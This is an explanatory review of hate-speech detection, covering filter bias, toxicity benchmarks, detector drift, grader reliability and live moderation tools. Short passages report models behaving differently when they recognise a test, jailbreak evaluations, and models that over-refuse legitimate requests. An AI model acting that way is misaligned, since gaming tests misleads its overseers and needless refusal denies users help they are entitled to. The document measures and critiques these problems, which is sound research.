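| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

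C4's list and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people at least about one and a half times as often as mentions of cisgender people, but the other three filters did not. The pattern also does not hold for non-binary people. Llama Guard flagged 18.9% of mentions of them and MD-Judge flagged 23.8%, both below the rates for men.

The team calculated the table's rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the 38% for Llama Guard is not the share of all sentences about transgender people that it flags. (The four filter rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, when they should total at least 100% on such a set, so either the description or the rates must be slightly off.) C4's list had flagged most of the transgender mentions in the set, so many of them probably came from sexual pages. An unbiased guard model that flagged pornography would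 then show a gap too. Separating bias from the flagging of pornography would require comparing sentences that differ only in the identity word, such as those built from HateCheck's templates.

In the most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of those sentences contained a word on C4's blocklist, so sexual advertising is a likelier explanation than a general bias against Central Americans.

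### What the filters passed, and what people would keep

The team also ran the guard models on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Each guard model classified between 3,921 (1.5%) and 10,800 (4.2%) of them as unsafe. Many of these flags were unrelated to hate. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters is built to detect. But MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences for "representation and toxicity", which three of the four filters also target.

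Stranisci and colleagues treat these 2,948 sentences as harm that the filters missed. They are about 1.1% of the unflagged set, which would be a lot of missed hate given how rare hate is on the web. But the figure comes only from MD-Judge's labels, and the team's human check gives reason to doubt them.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that guard models flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence explaining how doctors examine warts, and the students wanted to keep it.

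The team chose the 500 sentences to over-represent cases where filters and guard models disagreed, and in such cases at least one system is likely to be wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary web text. The students agreed on 85% of decisions, but because they kept most sentences, much of that agreement could be chance, and kappa was only 0.46. Their standard was also lenient. They wanted to keep some advertisements for call girls because removing them would make sex workers less visible, and many developers would decide differently. The check supports the claim that these systems flag a good deal of text that a thoughtful reader would keep, but two readers are too few to establish how much.

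The guard model results are also open to doubt because these models are designed for conversations, and the team gave them single web sentences as if a user had typed them. When a guard model receives "Our call girls in Hyderabad are professional" as a message, it has no information about whether the user wants a translation, an advertisement or advice about a scam. The test is reasonable for developers cleaning web data with a guard model, or for users who paste web text into a chatbot. It provides little evidence about how often guard models interrupt ordinary conversations with transgender people. However, the format alone doesn't explain the gaps between groups, because every sentence had it.

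### Hate that the same detectors miss

A detector that gives too much weight to identity words can also miss hate against the same people. If the word "gay" accounts for much of a high score, an attack that replaces it with a coded term will score lower. Raising the threshold to avoid blocking harmless mentions then lets even more of these coded attacks through.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

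Perspective also flagged harmless text and missed hateful text. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which it flagged "Fucking love this" but missed a sentence praising Adolf Hitler. The 2026 review of Perspective by Hartmann and colleagues cites a study in which Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. Outsiders could measure such errors but could not trace their causes, because Jigsaw did not document who had annotated its data or how.

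In the 2026 audit, the Hatebase word list flagged fewer mentions of transgender people than of cisgender people because it lacks slurs against transgender people. A low flag rate for a group can therefore mean either that a filter keeps harmless text about them or that it misses attacks on them.

### Remedies and how well they work

The easiest remedy is to stop filtering web data with word lists, as Dodge and colleagues recommend. This prevents the losses they measured but leaves more pornography and abuse for another filter to remove.

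Dixon and colleagues added missing harmless examples to a classifier's training data. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the identity terms most overrepresented in toxic examples, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples down to the average. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 template sentences, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell by about a sixth. Adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Nobody has to label the added passages, but the method helps only with terms that the developer thought to include, and it doesn't help with dialect.

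Zhou and colleagues tried changing the training instead. In one method, the developer trains the main classifier alongside a simple one that receives only suspect words. The simple classifier learns what those words predict, and the developer then discards it. Another method trains only on the third of the examples that are hardest for a model to classify, where suspect words are less reliable clues. The last two columns show how many harmless tweets each classifier flagged.

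| Training method | Accuracy | Harmless tweets with identity terms flagged | Harmless tweets with swear words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| With a second classifier for swear words | 89.7% | 14.0% | 43.7% |
| Only the hardest third of the data | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% |

The second classifier made the detector less likely to flag swearing, but also less accurate overall and somewhat worse on identity terms. Training on the hardest examples improved results on identity terms without reducing accuracy, though the test set contained only 602 tweets with such terms. Neither approach solved the problem of dialect.

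Zhou and colleagues reduced dialect bias more by correcting the training labels than by trying to remove the bias during training. They used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English, and changed a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier found the rewritten version harmless. They present this as a demonstration, because the new labels depend on an automatic translation and on the judgment of a biased classifier.

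It may be better to collect good labels from the start. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. When the workers saw only the tweet, 42.5% of their answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more cautiously to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment does not show which answers were right.

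Native speakers would be better judges, but they also disagree. The three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study mostly agreed on whether a text contained features of African American English, but they hardly agreed on whether it reinforced a stereotype. Attitudes to reclaimed slurs also vary, and Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) report in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that automated moderation does not capture this variety. A developer who reduces such disagreement to a single label chooses whose view the detector will enforce.

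## Measuring how much hate a model produces

To measure how much hate a model produces, testers choose a set of prompts, have the model write several replies to each, score every reply with a detector, and combine the scores into one number. They need several replies because a model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply on one try may get a slur on the next.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

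Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for later tests with *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, so the team drew 25,000 from each quarter of the score range instead of sampling at random. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long, as the prompt. Around 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic and 77,000 were not. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective scored the continuations.

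The team reported two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the worst continuation of each prompt, averaged over all the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. For N prompts with 25 continuations each:

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × the sum, over all prompts, of the highest of the 25 scores

toxicity probability = (number of prompts whose highest score is at least 0.5) / N

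The table works through an invented test with four prompts and only five continuations of each.

| Prompt | Scores of the five continuations | Highest | At least one toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.62, 0.04 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.02, 0.03, 0.11, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.11 | No |
| C | 0.71, 0.85, 0.55, 0.30, 0.64 | 0.85 | Yes |
| D | 0.20, 0.45, 0.33, 0.12, 0.25 | 0.45 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.11 + 0.85 + 0.45) / 4, or 0.51, and the toxicity probability is 2 in 4, or 50%. Both depend only on the most toxic continuation of each prompt. Prompts A and C therefore count equally toward the toxicity probability, although only one of A's continuations was toxic and four of C's were.

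Later tests added measures of a model's typical behaviour. The toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that are toxic, here 5 of 20, or 25%. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, also reports average toxicity, the mean of all the scores, here 0.28. Readers who saw only the 50% figure or only the 25% figure could form quite different impressions of the same model.

The number of continuations matters too. If every continuation has the same probability q of being toxic, the chance of getting at least one toxic continuation in k tries is

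1 − (1 − q)^k

Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of a model's continuations of a prompt is toxic, so it rises with the number of continuations sampled. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability is 22% for 25 continuations and 5% for five. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% on harmless prompts with 25 continuations each, but as few as 2.6% of its continuations may have been toxic.

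This affects one of the results in the original study, in which Gehman and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Banning a list of swear words and slurs lowered the toxicity probability on harmless prompts only from 48% to 43%. Training the model further on harmless text lowered it to 23%, and PPLM, a method that steers the model with a toxicity classifier as it writes, lowered it to 17%. But PPLM was so slow that they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. With 10 continuations, the further-trained model's 23% could have been as low as 10%, so PPLM may not have been the better method.

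The five models in the study had similar toxicity probabilities, 44–60% on harmless prompts and 82–90% on toxic ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than the far smaller GPT-2. The harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text often ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which is likely to be followed by an insult.

### HELM, the GPT-4 report and ToxiGen

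The test spread widely because it was automatic and produced a single number. In 2022, Stanford researchers included it in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which ran 30 well-known models through the same tests. HELM's main toxicity measure was the toxic fraction, and each model wrote five continuations per prompt. Stanford AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a catalogue entry on the test, cautions that these results are not directly comparable with the original ones, which used 25 continuations per prompt.

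In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used the same prompts and reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. By then, developers were tuning models to refuse or deflect, so a half-finished sentence from a web page was no longer a very hard test.

A continuation can also be hateful without being rude, and the ToxiGen dataset covers this kind of hate. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built it by prompting GPT-3 with example statements about a minority group to generate similar ones. It contains about 274,000 hateful and harmless statements about 13 groups, nearly all without slurs or swear words. Testers can use the statements as prompts and score the replies with a classifier trained on ToxiGen, which detects implied hostility better than a general toxicity detector does.

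When Meta tested Llama 2 this way, the largest base model wrote toxic text in response to 24.6% of the prompts, and the chat version did so for 0.01%. The improvement is real, but every new chat model now scores close to zero, so researchers can no longer use the test to tell them apart.

### How retraining Perspective changed the results

The operators of the HELM benchmark add new models over time. They scored each model's continuations with Perspective when they added the model, and did not rescore older ones. Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective in the meantime, so the leaderboard compared scores from different versions of the detector.

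Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The original scores dated from September 2020 or earlier.

| | Published scores | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
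| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to harmless, and 232 changed from harmless to toxic. The team reports a net reduction of 49%, though the counts in the table give 46%. Using a narrower score than toxicity would not have helped, because the distributions of all of Perspective's other scores, including identity attack, had also shifted.

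The team then rescored the continuations of all 37 models that HELM covered by April 2023. On the toxic fraction for toxic prompts, 13 models' scores changed, and there were 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 changed the most. Its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd (first place is the least toxic). A Microsoft model fell two places although its score stayed at 9.6%. Most score changes were tiny, and they moved models so far only because many models were nearly tied. The least toxic models, most of them from Cohere, stayed near the top. The rescoring therefore gives more reason to doubt small gaps between models than to doubt the ranking as a whole.

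Researchers who noticed the problem often scored their own model's continuations with the current version of Perspective but kept the 2020 labels that divided the prompts into toxic and harmless. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than they did when both prompts and continuations were scored with the current version.

Suppose, for example, that a model's worst continuation scores 0.9 for each of two harsh prompts, 0.6 for each of two borderline prompts, and 0.3 for each of two mild prompts. If the old labels count the borderline prompts as toxic, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.75 for toxic prompts and 0.3 for harmless ones. If the new labels count them as harmless, both figures rise, to 0.9 and 0.45, even though the model's text is the same.

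The authors advise researchers to rescore all the text in a comparison with one version of the detector. Researchers won't be able to do this with Perspective after it closes. Anyone who has stored the continuations can still rescore them with another detector, but no one will be able to check or update a score published without its text.

### When one detector does every job

Even a detector that never changed would give misleading results if developers used it at every stage. Hartmann and colleagues point out that developers used Perspective to label benchmarks, filter training data and grade the models trained on that data, a practice that rewarded Perspective's errors instead of exposing them.

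Suppose a web collection contains 100 hateful pages, and a detector flags the 80 that attack a group openly but misses the 20 that use coded terms. A developer filters the collection with this detector and trains a model on the rest. The model writes far fewer open attacks, but it has learned from the coded pages. When the developer grades the model's output with the same detector, it misses the coded hate again, so the measured amount of hate is close to zero.

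Using the same detector to filter training data and score the model also hides false positives. If the detector treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity, the filter deletes harmless pages about gay people, so the model learns less about gay people and mentions them less often. The detector then flags fewer of the model's replies as toxic, and the developer gets a better score partly because the filter made a mistake.

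RealToxicityPrompts also used Perspective scores to label its prompts as toxic or non-toxic, so a prompt containing coded hate would probably be labeled non-toxic. If the model continues it in the same style, Perspective is likely to score the continuation as harmless too, and the results would not show either error.

Few researchers have graded the same models in two ways, so it is hard to say how much this circularity matters in practice. When Coalson and colleagues did, a second detector still showed a benefit from filtering with Detoxify, but a smaller one. This suggests that circularity exaggerates the benefit of filtering but does not account for all of it. Two detectors can also miss the same kinds of hate speech, particularly if both were trained on Jigsaw's data.

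Human judgment is a better check. Gehman and colleagues labeled two samples of text themselves and compared their labels with Perspective's. The labels matched on 88 of 100 web documents written by people and 80 of 100 texts written by GPT-2. With samples this small, that difference could be chance. The correlation between their judgments and Perspective's scores was also lower for GPT-2's texts, at 0.65 compared with 0.83 for the human ones, and this gap is harder to attribute to chance. Perspective therefore seems to have been less accurate on GPT-2's writing than on human writing in the study that made it the standard tool for evaluating model output.

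### What system cards report now

Leading developers now publish their hate results in system cards, and they mostly use graders instead of toxicity scores. In an addendum to its GPT-5 card, OpenAI says it evaluates replies with "LLM-based grading models". A grader can read the whole conversation and judge the reply against a written policy. It can recognise that "Yes, of course" is hateful as an answer to a hateful question, which Perspective could not do.

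The prompts have also changed. OpenAI's standard tests became too easy, so it replaced them with Production Benchmarks, conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. The table shows the not_unsafe scores (the share of replies that pass) from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The hate test now also covers harassment, because the earlier hate and harassment tests overlapped. The image test pairs a picture with text to make a disallowed request. The table includes gore for contrast.

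| Model | Hate | Hate, with images | Gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.808 | 0.981 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.927 | 0.988 | 0.877 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.943 | 0.988 | 0.831 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.708 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.585 |

Hate is now one of the categories in which these models do best, but part of the large improvement in scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 may come from how OpenAI built the test. It chose cases that its existing models were handling badly, so those models were bound to score poorly. A new model that failed just as often, but on different conversations, would score better.

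OpenAI acknowledges the same effect in a jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol resists only 5.8% of the attacks in one biology category, while Astra resists 97.3%. OpenAI says low scores are expected for the older models because it designed the prompts to defeat them. It took half the prompts in each jailbreak test from an attacker model it had not used in training, to test whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks.

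For Astra, OpenAI renamed its main measure the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations, except for a drop on hateful image requests that was not statistically significant.

Both cards describe the model without the additional safeguards that OpenAI runs around it, so their scores are useful for judging the training but do not measure how often hate reaches ChatGPT users.

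### Tests for needless refusal

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of how much hate it produces. It would also be useless to a teacher preparing a lesson on Nazi propaganda, a moderator asking whether a word is a slur, or someone who wants help answering an abusive message. Evaluations should therefore report a second score for how the model handles harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

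OpenAI now plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. According to its chart, Astra does better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's evaluations, Astra also appeared less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats, which can make an answer irritating even when the model doesn't refuse. Measuring helpfulness is necessary because a model can score higher on safety by refusing more requests of every kind. The smaller GPT-6 Luna resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models, but OpenAI notes that some of its higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate.

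A separate test of Astra's biology safeguards shows the trade-off. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Reporting only the first comparison would hide the rise in blocked harmless requests, from one in 100 to about one in 21.

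In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that the model gave harmless responses to a high share of single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Both results combine many kinds of harm, so a model could refuse too many questions about religion or ethnicity and still have a low over-refusal rate overall. A developer worried about hate speech would need both figures for that category alone.

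### What a near-perfect score means

A score of 1.000 means that the grader found no violation in one set of conversations. The strength of this evidence depends first on the size of the set. In its August 2026 update, OpenAI gave hate scores of 0.982 for Sol and 0.965 for Luna. The smallest set that could produce both scores has 57 conversations, with one failure for Sol and two for Luna, but the real set may be larger. With 57 conversations, a model that failed on 5% of such conversations would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

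Changes in the scores are also hard to attribute to the models. The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.000 and the June version scored 0.965, which could be a difference of two replies. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in hate between the June version and either August model. It tested the August models at their lowest reasoning setting because most people use them that way, and their results could differ at a higher setting.

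A score on hard cases also doesn't measure how often hate occurs in normal use. To estimate that, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT text conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. It has the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation and labels the new replies automatically. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol produces 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. Sol's failure rate on the hard hate cases was about 200 times as high, although the two tests may not cover exactly the same violations.

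The simulation is a better guide to what people will encounter. To check it, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with GPT-5.5's real replies. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors in the rarer categories. But both the simulated and real replies were labeled automatically, so the comparison doesn't test whether the grader's labels are correct.

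At such low rates, the grader has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would report 10 violations per 100,000 replies even for a model that produced no harassment. OpenAI concedes that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour but considers them useful for showing a direction. That is reasonable when comparing two similar models, because the grader's mistakes should affect both about equally. The absolute figure of 8.6 is much less certain, though testers can correct it if they know the grader's error rates.

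Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI looked for signs of this in simulated coding tasks and found them in the written reasoning of 8.8% of Astra's attempts and 2.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. No comparable results are available for hate tests. The newer method has another advantage here, because conversations drawn from real use should look less like a test than a half-finished sentence containing a slur.

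### How reliable graders are

The GPT-5.6 card gives no error rates for the grader that produced its hate scores. When the Instant model in the GPT-5.2 card scored lower than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI traced some of the apparent failures to grader errors.

Published studies of hate speech give reason for caution, though none tested the graders that OpenAI or Anthropic use. GPT-4o caught only 61% of the pages promoting hate or violence in Mendu and colleagues' test. If a grader with the same recall gave a failure rate of 1.8% with no false alarms, the true rate would be about 3%.

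Small changes in a grader's instructions can also alter the result. In Dragomir's thesis, changing the definition in Qwen's instructions made it flag fewer harmless texts but miss more hateful ones. A developer who made such a change between two releases would report less hate even if the model had not improved. Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective had the same effect, but here the developer controls the grader and can run the old and new versions on the same replies. A stronger grader than Qwen may be less sensitive to wording.

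Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku flagged harmless news comments far more often if the comments used the word "you" several times. Chatbots often address the user as "you", so this could be a serious problem in grading their replies, but the study tested only comments written by people.

Errors like these skew comparisons between models with different styles. If a user sends two models a message calling an ethnic group vermin, one might answer "I can't help with that," while the other repeats the claim, explains why it is false and objects to it. Detectors have long mistaken such objections for hate, and a grader that does the same would fail the second model, although many people would prefer its answer. Tuning that model to improve its score would then teach it to refuse.

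Graders can also reintroduce the circularity that made Perspective's results hard to trust. OpenAI credits some of Astra's better alignment to changes in how it grades replies during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards replies a grader approves of. If the training and test graders miss the same kinds of hateful text, the model can learn to write such text, and its score will rise. OpenAI already reserves an attacker model for its jailbreak tests. Reserving a grader for testing, preferably one from another developer, would make it less likely that both graders miss the same text. Becker and colleagues' replication of HateBench, for instance, used GPT-5 mini as a judge.

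## Screening conversations as they happen

A model that does well in safety tests will still write some hateful replies once millions of people use it, and some of those people will send it hateful messages. Many developers therefore run detectors on live conversations, where each decision affects a user waiting for an answer.

### One exchange, from message to reply

Suppose a neighbour texts a woman that Muslims are vermin, and she pastes the message into a chatbot and asks for help replying. A screened system can score her prompt before the model receives it, then score the model's reply, either while the model is writing or once the reply is complete. After each check, the system can pass the text on, block it, redirect the conversation with a prepared message, or let the text through and log it for a reviewer.

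A user might paste in hate speech that a neighbour directed at her and make a harmless request about it. A detector that only looks for hateful language will block her message, so she gets a refusal.

Jais-chat, an Arabic and English chatbot, has a screen that could make this mistake. According to *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), one classifier checks each message for hate speech and another checks it for offensive language. If either classifier flags the message, the user gets a refusal and the model never receives it. A word list that draws on the same list of "bad words" as C4's filter also blocks messages this way. The paper describes no detector for the chatbot's replies. To keep those safe, it describes safety training and a standing instruction to avoid racist, sexist and other harmful content.

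The hate speech classifier had an accuracy of 96.6% and an F1 score of 81.02% on 1,000 validation examples. The offensive language classifier had an accuracy of 94.8% and an F1 score of 91.04%. The hate speech classifier is worse at detecting hate speech than its scores suggest. An accuracy of 96.6% means 34 mistakes, and with 34 mistakes, an F1 of 81.02% must be a macro average, which is the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. To get that average, the classifier must have caught 30 hateful texts and passed 936 harmless ones, so its F1 for hate speech alone is about 64%. About 5% of the texts in the full dataset are hateful, so the classifier probably caught 30 of roughly 50.

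The more recent voice model GPT-Live-1 has checks on what both the user and the model say. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), these checks can steer or interrupt the reply and, in higher-risk cases, end the call. On difficult synthetic prompts about hate, GPT-Live-1 scored 1.00 for safety, compared with 0.87 for the previous voice model. These scores rate the models' replies, and OpenAI gives no error rates for the live checks.

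### Checking a reply before it is finished

Most chatbots show a reply as the model writes it, which leaves little time to check it. Developers who use OpenAI's service can request moderation scores along with a reply. But if the application streams the reply, OpenAI sends the scores only after the text is complete, when the user may have already read it. The check can also fail and return an error, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to show an unchecked reply.

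The alternative is to check each token as it appears. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard does this by labeling all the text written so far each time a token is added (*SalamahBench*, 2026). Other tools attach a small classifier to the internal activity of the model that is writing. *NExT-Guard* (2026) lists one of these, SCM, among existing streaming screens.

A streaming screen can stop a reply mid-sentence, but the user will already have seen the words before that point. It also has to classify text without the context that follows. If the chatbot in the example writes "Muslims are vermin is what your neighbour wants you to believe", the first three words look like hate speech.

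The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of a reply. When *NExT-Guard* scores these tools, it counts a reply as unsafe if the screen triggers at any point. If a screen wrongly triggered on one harmless token in 100,000, it would interrupt about 0.5% of harmless 500-token replies. A developer can reduce this problem by holding back each sentence until the detector has checked it, which gives the detector more context and adds only a short delay for the user.

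### How the main tools work

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a classifier with fixed categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the original by adding a small output network for each category to a GPT model. Training on public datasets prepared the classifier poorly for real traffic, which was longer and often contained worked examples for the model to copy. On that traffic, the AUPRC for hate rose from 0.551 with public and synthetic training text to 0.843 after the team added 60,000 labelled samples of the traffic.

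Only 0.17% of randomly selected samples were hateful. The team therefore also picked texts to which the current model gave high or uncertain scores, which raised the share to 3.09%.

OpenAI's current moderation endpoint dates from 2024 and uses a model built on GPT-4o. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that this model did better than its predecessor in 98% of 40 languages. The improvement may be small in English. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the new model an AUPRC of 0.790 for hate, and the 2022 model scored 0.797 on what appears to be the same public test set.

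The guard model Llama Guard 3 sorts unsafe text into fourteen categories, one of which is hate. Google's ShieldGemma normally checks text against one rule at a time. It outputs "yes" if the text breaks the rule and "no" if it doesn't, and the probability of "yes" serves as a score on which the developer can set a threshold. Among newer versions, Llama Guard 4 also accepts images, and ShieldGemma 2 classifies only images.

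Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow and others would not (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). To find examples, the developers split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and text became "controversial" if the two models disagreed. An application can treat that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

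The table gives F1 scores from the same report. The first two columns are averages over seven English benchmarks covering many kinds of harm, and the last is for the English part of RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts.

| Guard model | Prompts | Replies | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 | 37.6 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 70.0 | 65.9 | 76.1 |
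| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict | 86.2 | 83.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, loose | 86.3 | 82.4 | 74.8 |

The Qwen Team reports higher averages for Qwen3Guard than the table shows, 90.0 for prompts and 83.9 for replies, because it takes the better mode for each benchmark. The table gives each mode's average separately because a developer has to choose one mode for a given application. Qwen3Guard still leads on replies, but both modes score slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0 on prompts.

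The last column matters most for hate speech. Qwen3Guard's score falls by 17 points in loose mode, so it must label much toxic text as merely controversial. Across 30 less common languages, the score falls from 83.9 to 43.9. Llama Guard does badly here, and its newer version does worse than the older one, perhaps because its categories do not cover ordinary rudeness.

All of these tools come with categories set by their makers, while gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the developer supplies with each text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and three levels of reasoning effort. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger one reached 46.3% accuracy on OpenAI's internal test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. These scores are low partly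 because the test gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets all of them right. TechInformed notes that the model can be too slow and need too much computing power to run on every message.

### Asking about the history of a slur

A user who asks where a racial slur comes from and when it became an insult has to write the slur. The table compares how each tool's rules apply to that request. The last column comes from interpreting the rules, not from testing the tools.

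| Tool | What its rule covers | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Jais-chat's word list | Any message with a listed word | Refuse, if the slur is on the list |
| OpenAI's endpoint | Text that expresses, incites or promotes hate | Pass |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text that demeans or dehumanises people for traits such as race | Pass |
| ShieldGemma | Harmful comments about protected groups, with racial slurs as an example | Unclear |
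| Qwen3Guard | "Unethical acts", which include hate speech, insults and offensive language | Safe or controversial |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the developer's policy covers | Depends on the policy |

OpenAI's 2022 labelling rules allow neutral statements about a group and hateful language quoted in order to comment on it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer could write a similar exception, such as "allow questions about the meaning or history of a slur, but flag its use against a person".

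The reply raises the same problem, since a good answer repeats the slur and may quote the people who used it. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. It advises developers to treat scores as signals rather than block content automatically.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* notes that some datasets label borderline requests safe, on the assumption that the model will answer responsibly, while others label them unsafe to keep risky text away from the model. These labeling policies affect benchmark scores. Qwen3Guard scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, which has a strict policy, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's more permissive dataset. For a question about a slur, it makes sense to let the request through and check the reply, because a refusal is certain to fail the user and a harmful answer is unlikely.

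### What independent tests found

*Lost in Moderation*, the 2025 audit of five commercial services by Hartmann and colleagues, used datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the results for two collections of human-written text. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments in which the abuse is mostly open, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implied stereotypes.

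| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five services missed far more hate when it was implied. Google's service missed the least in both collections, but it flagged at least half of the harmless texts, which would make it useless for blocking messages automatically. On a third collection of short, explicit posts, the services flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless ones.

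Some of these errors come from the thresholds, which developers can change. On SBIC, OpenAI's scores ranked a hateful text above a harmless one 81% of the time, but its decisions were right for only 67% of the texts. A lower threshold would probably have caught more hate without wrongly flagging too many harmless texts. Some of the apparent errors may also be labeling mistakes in the datasets. When two of the researchers read a sample of OpenAI's mistakes, they considered 10% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless.

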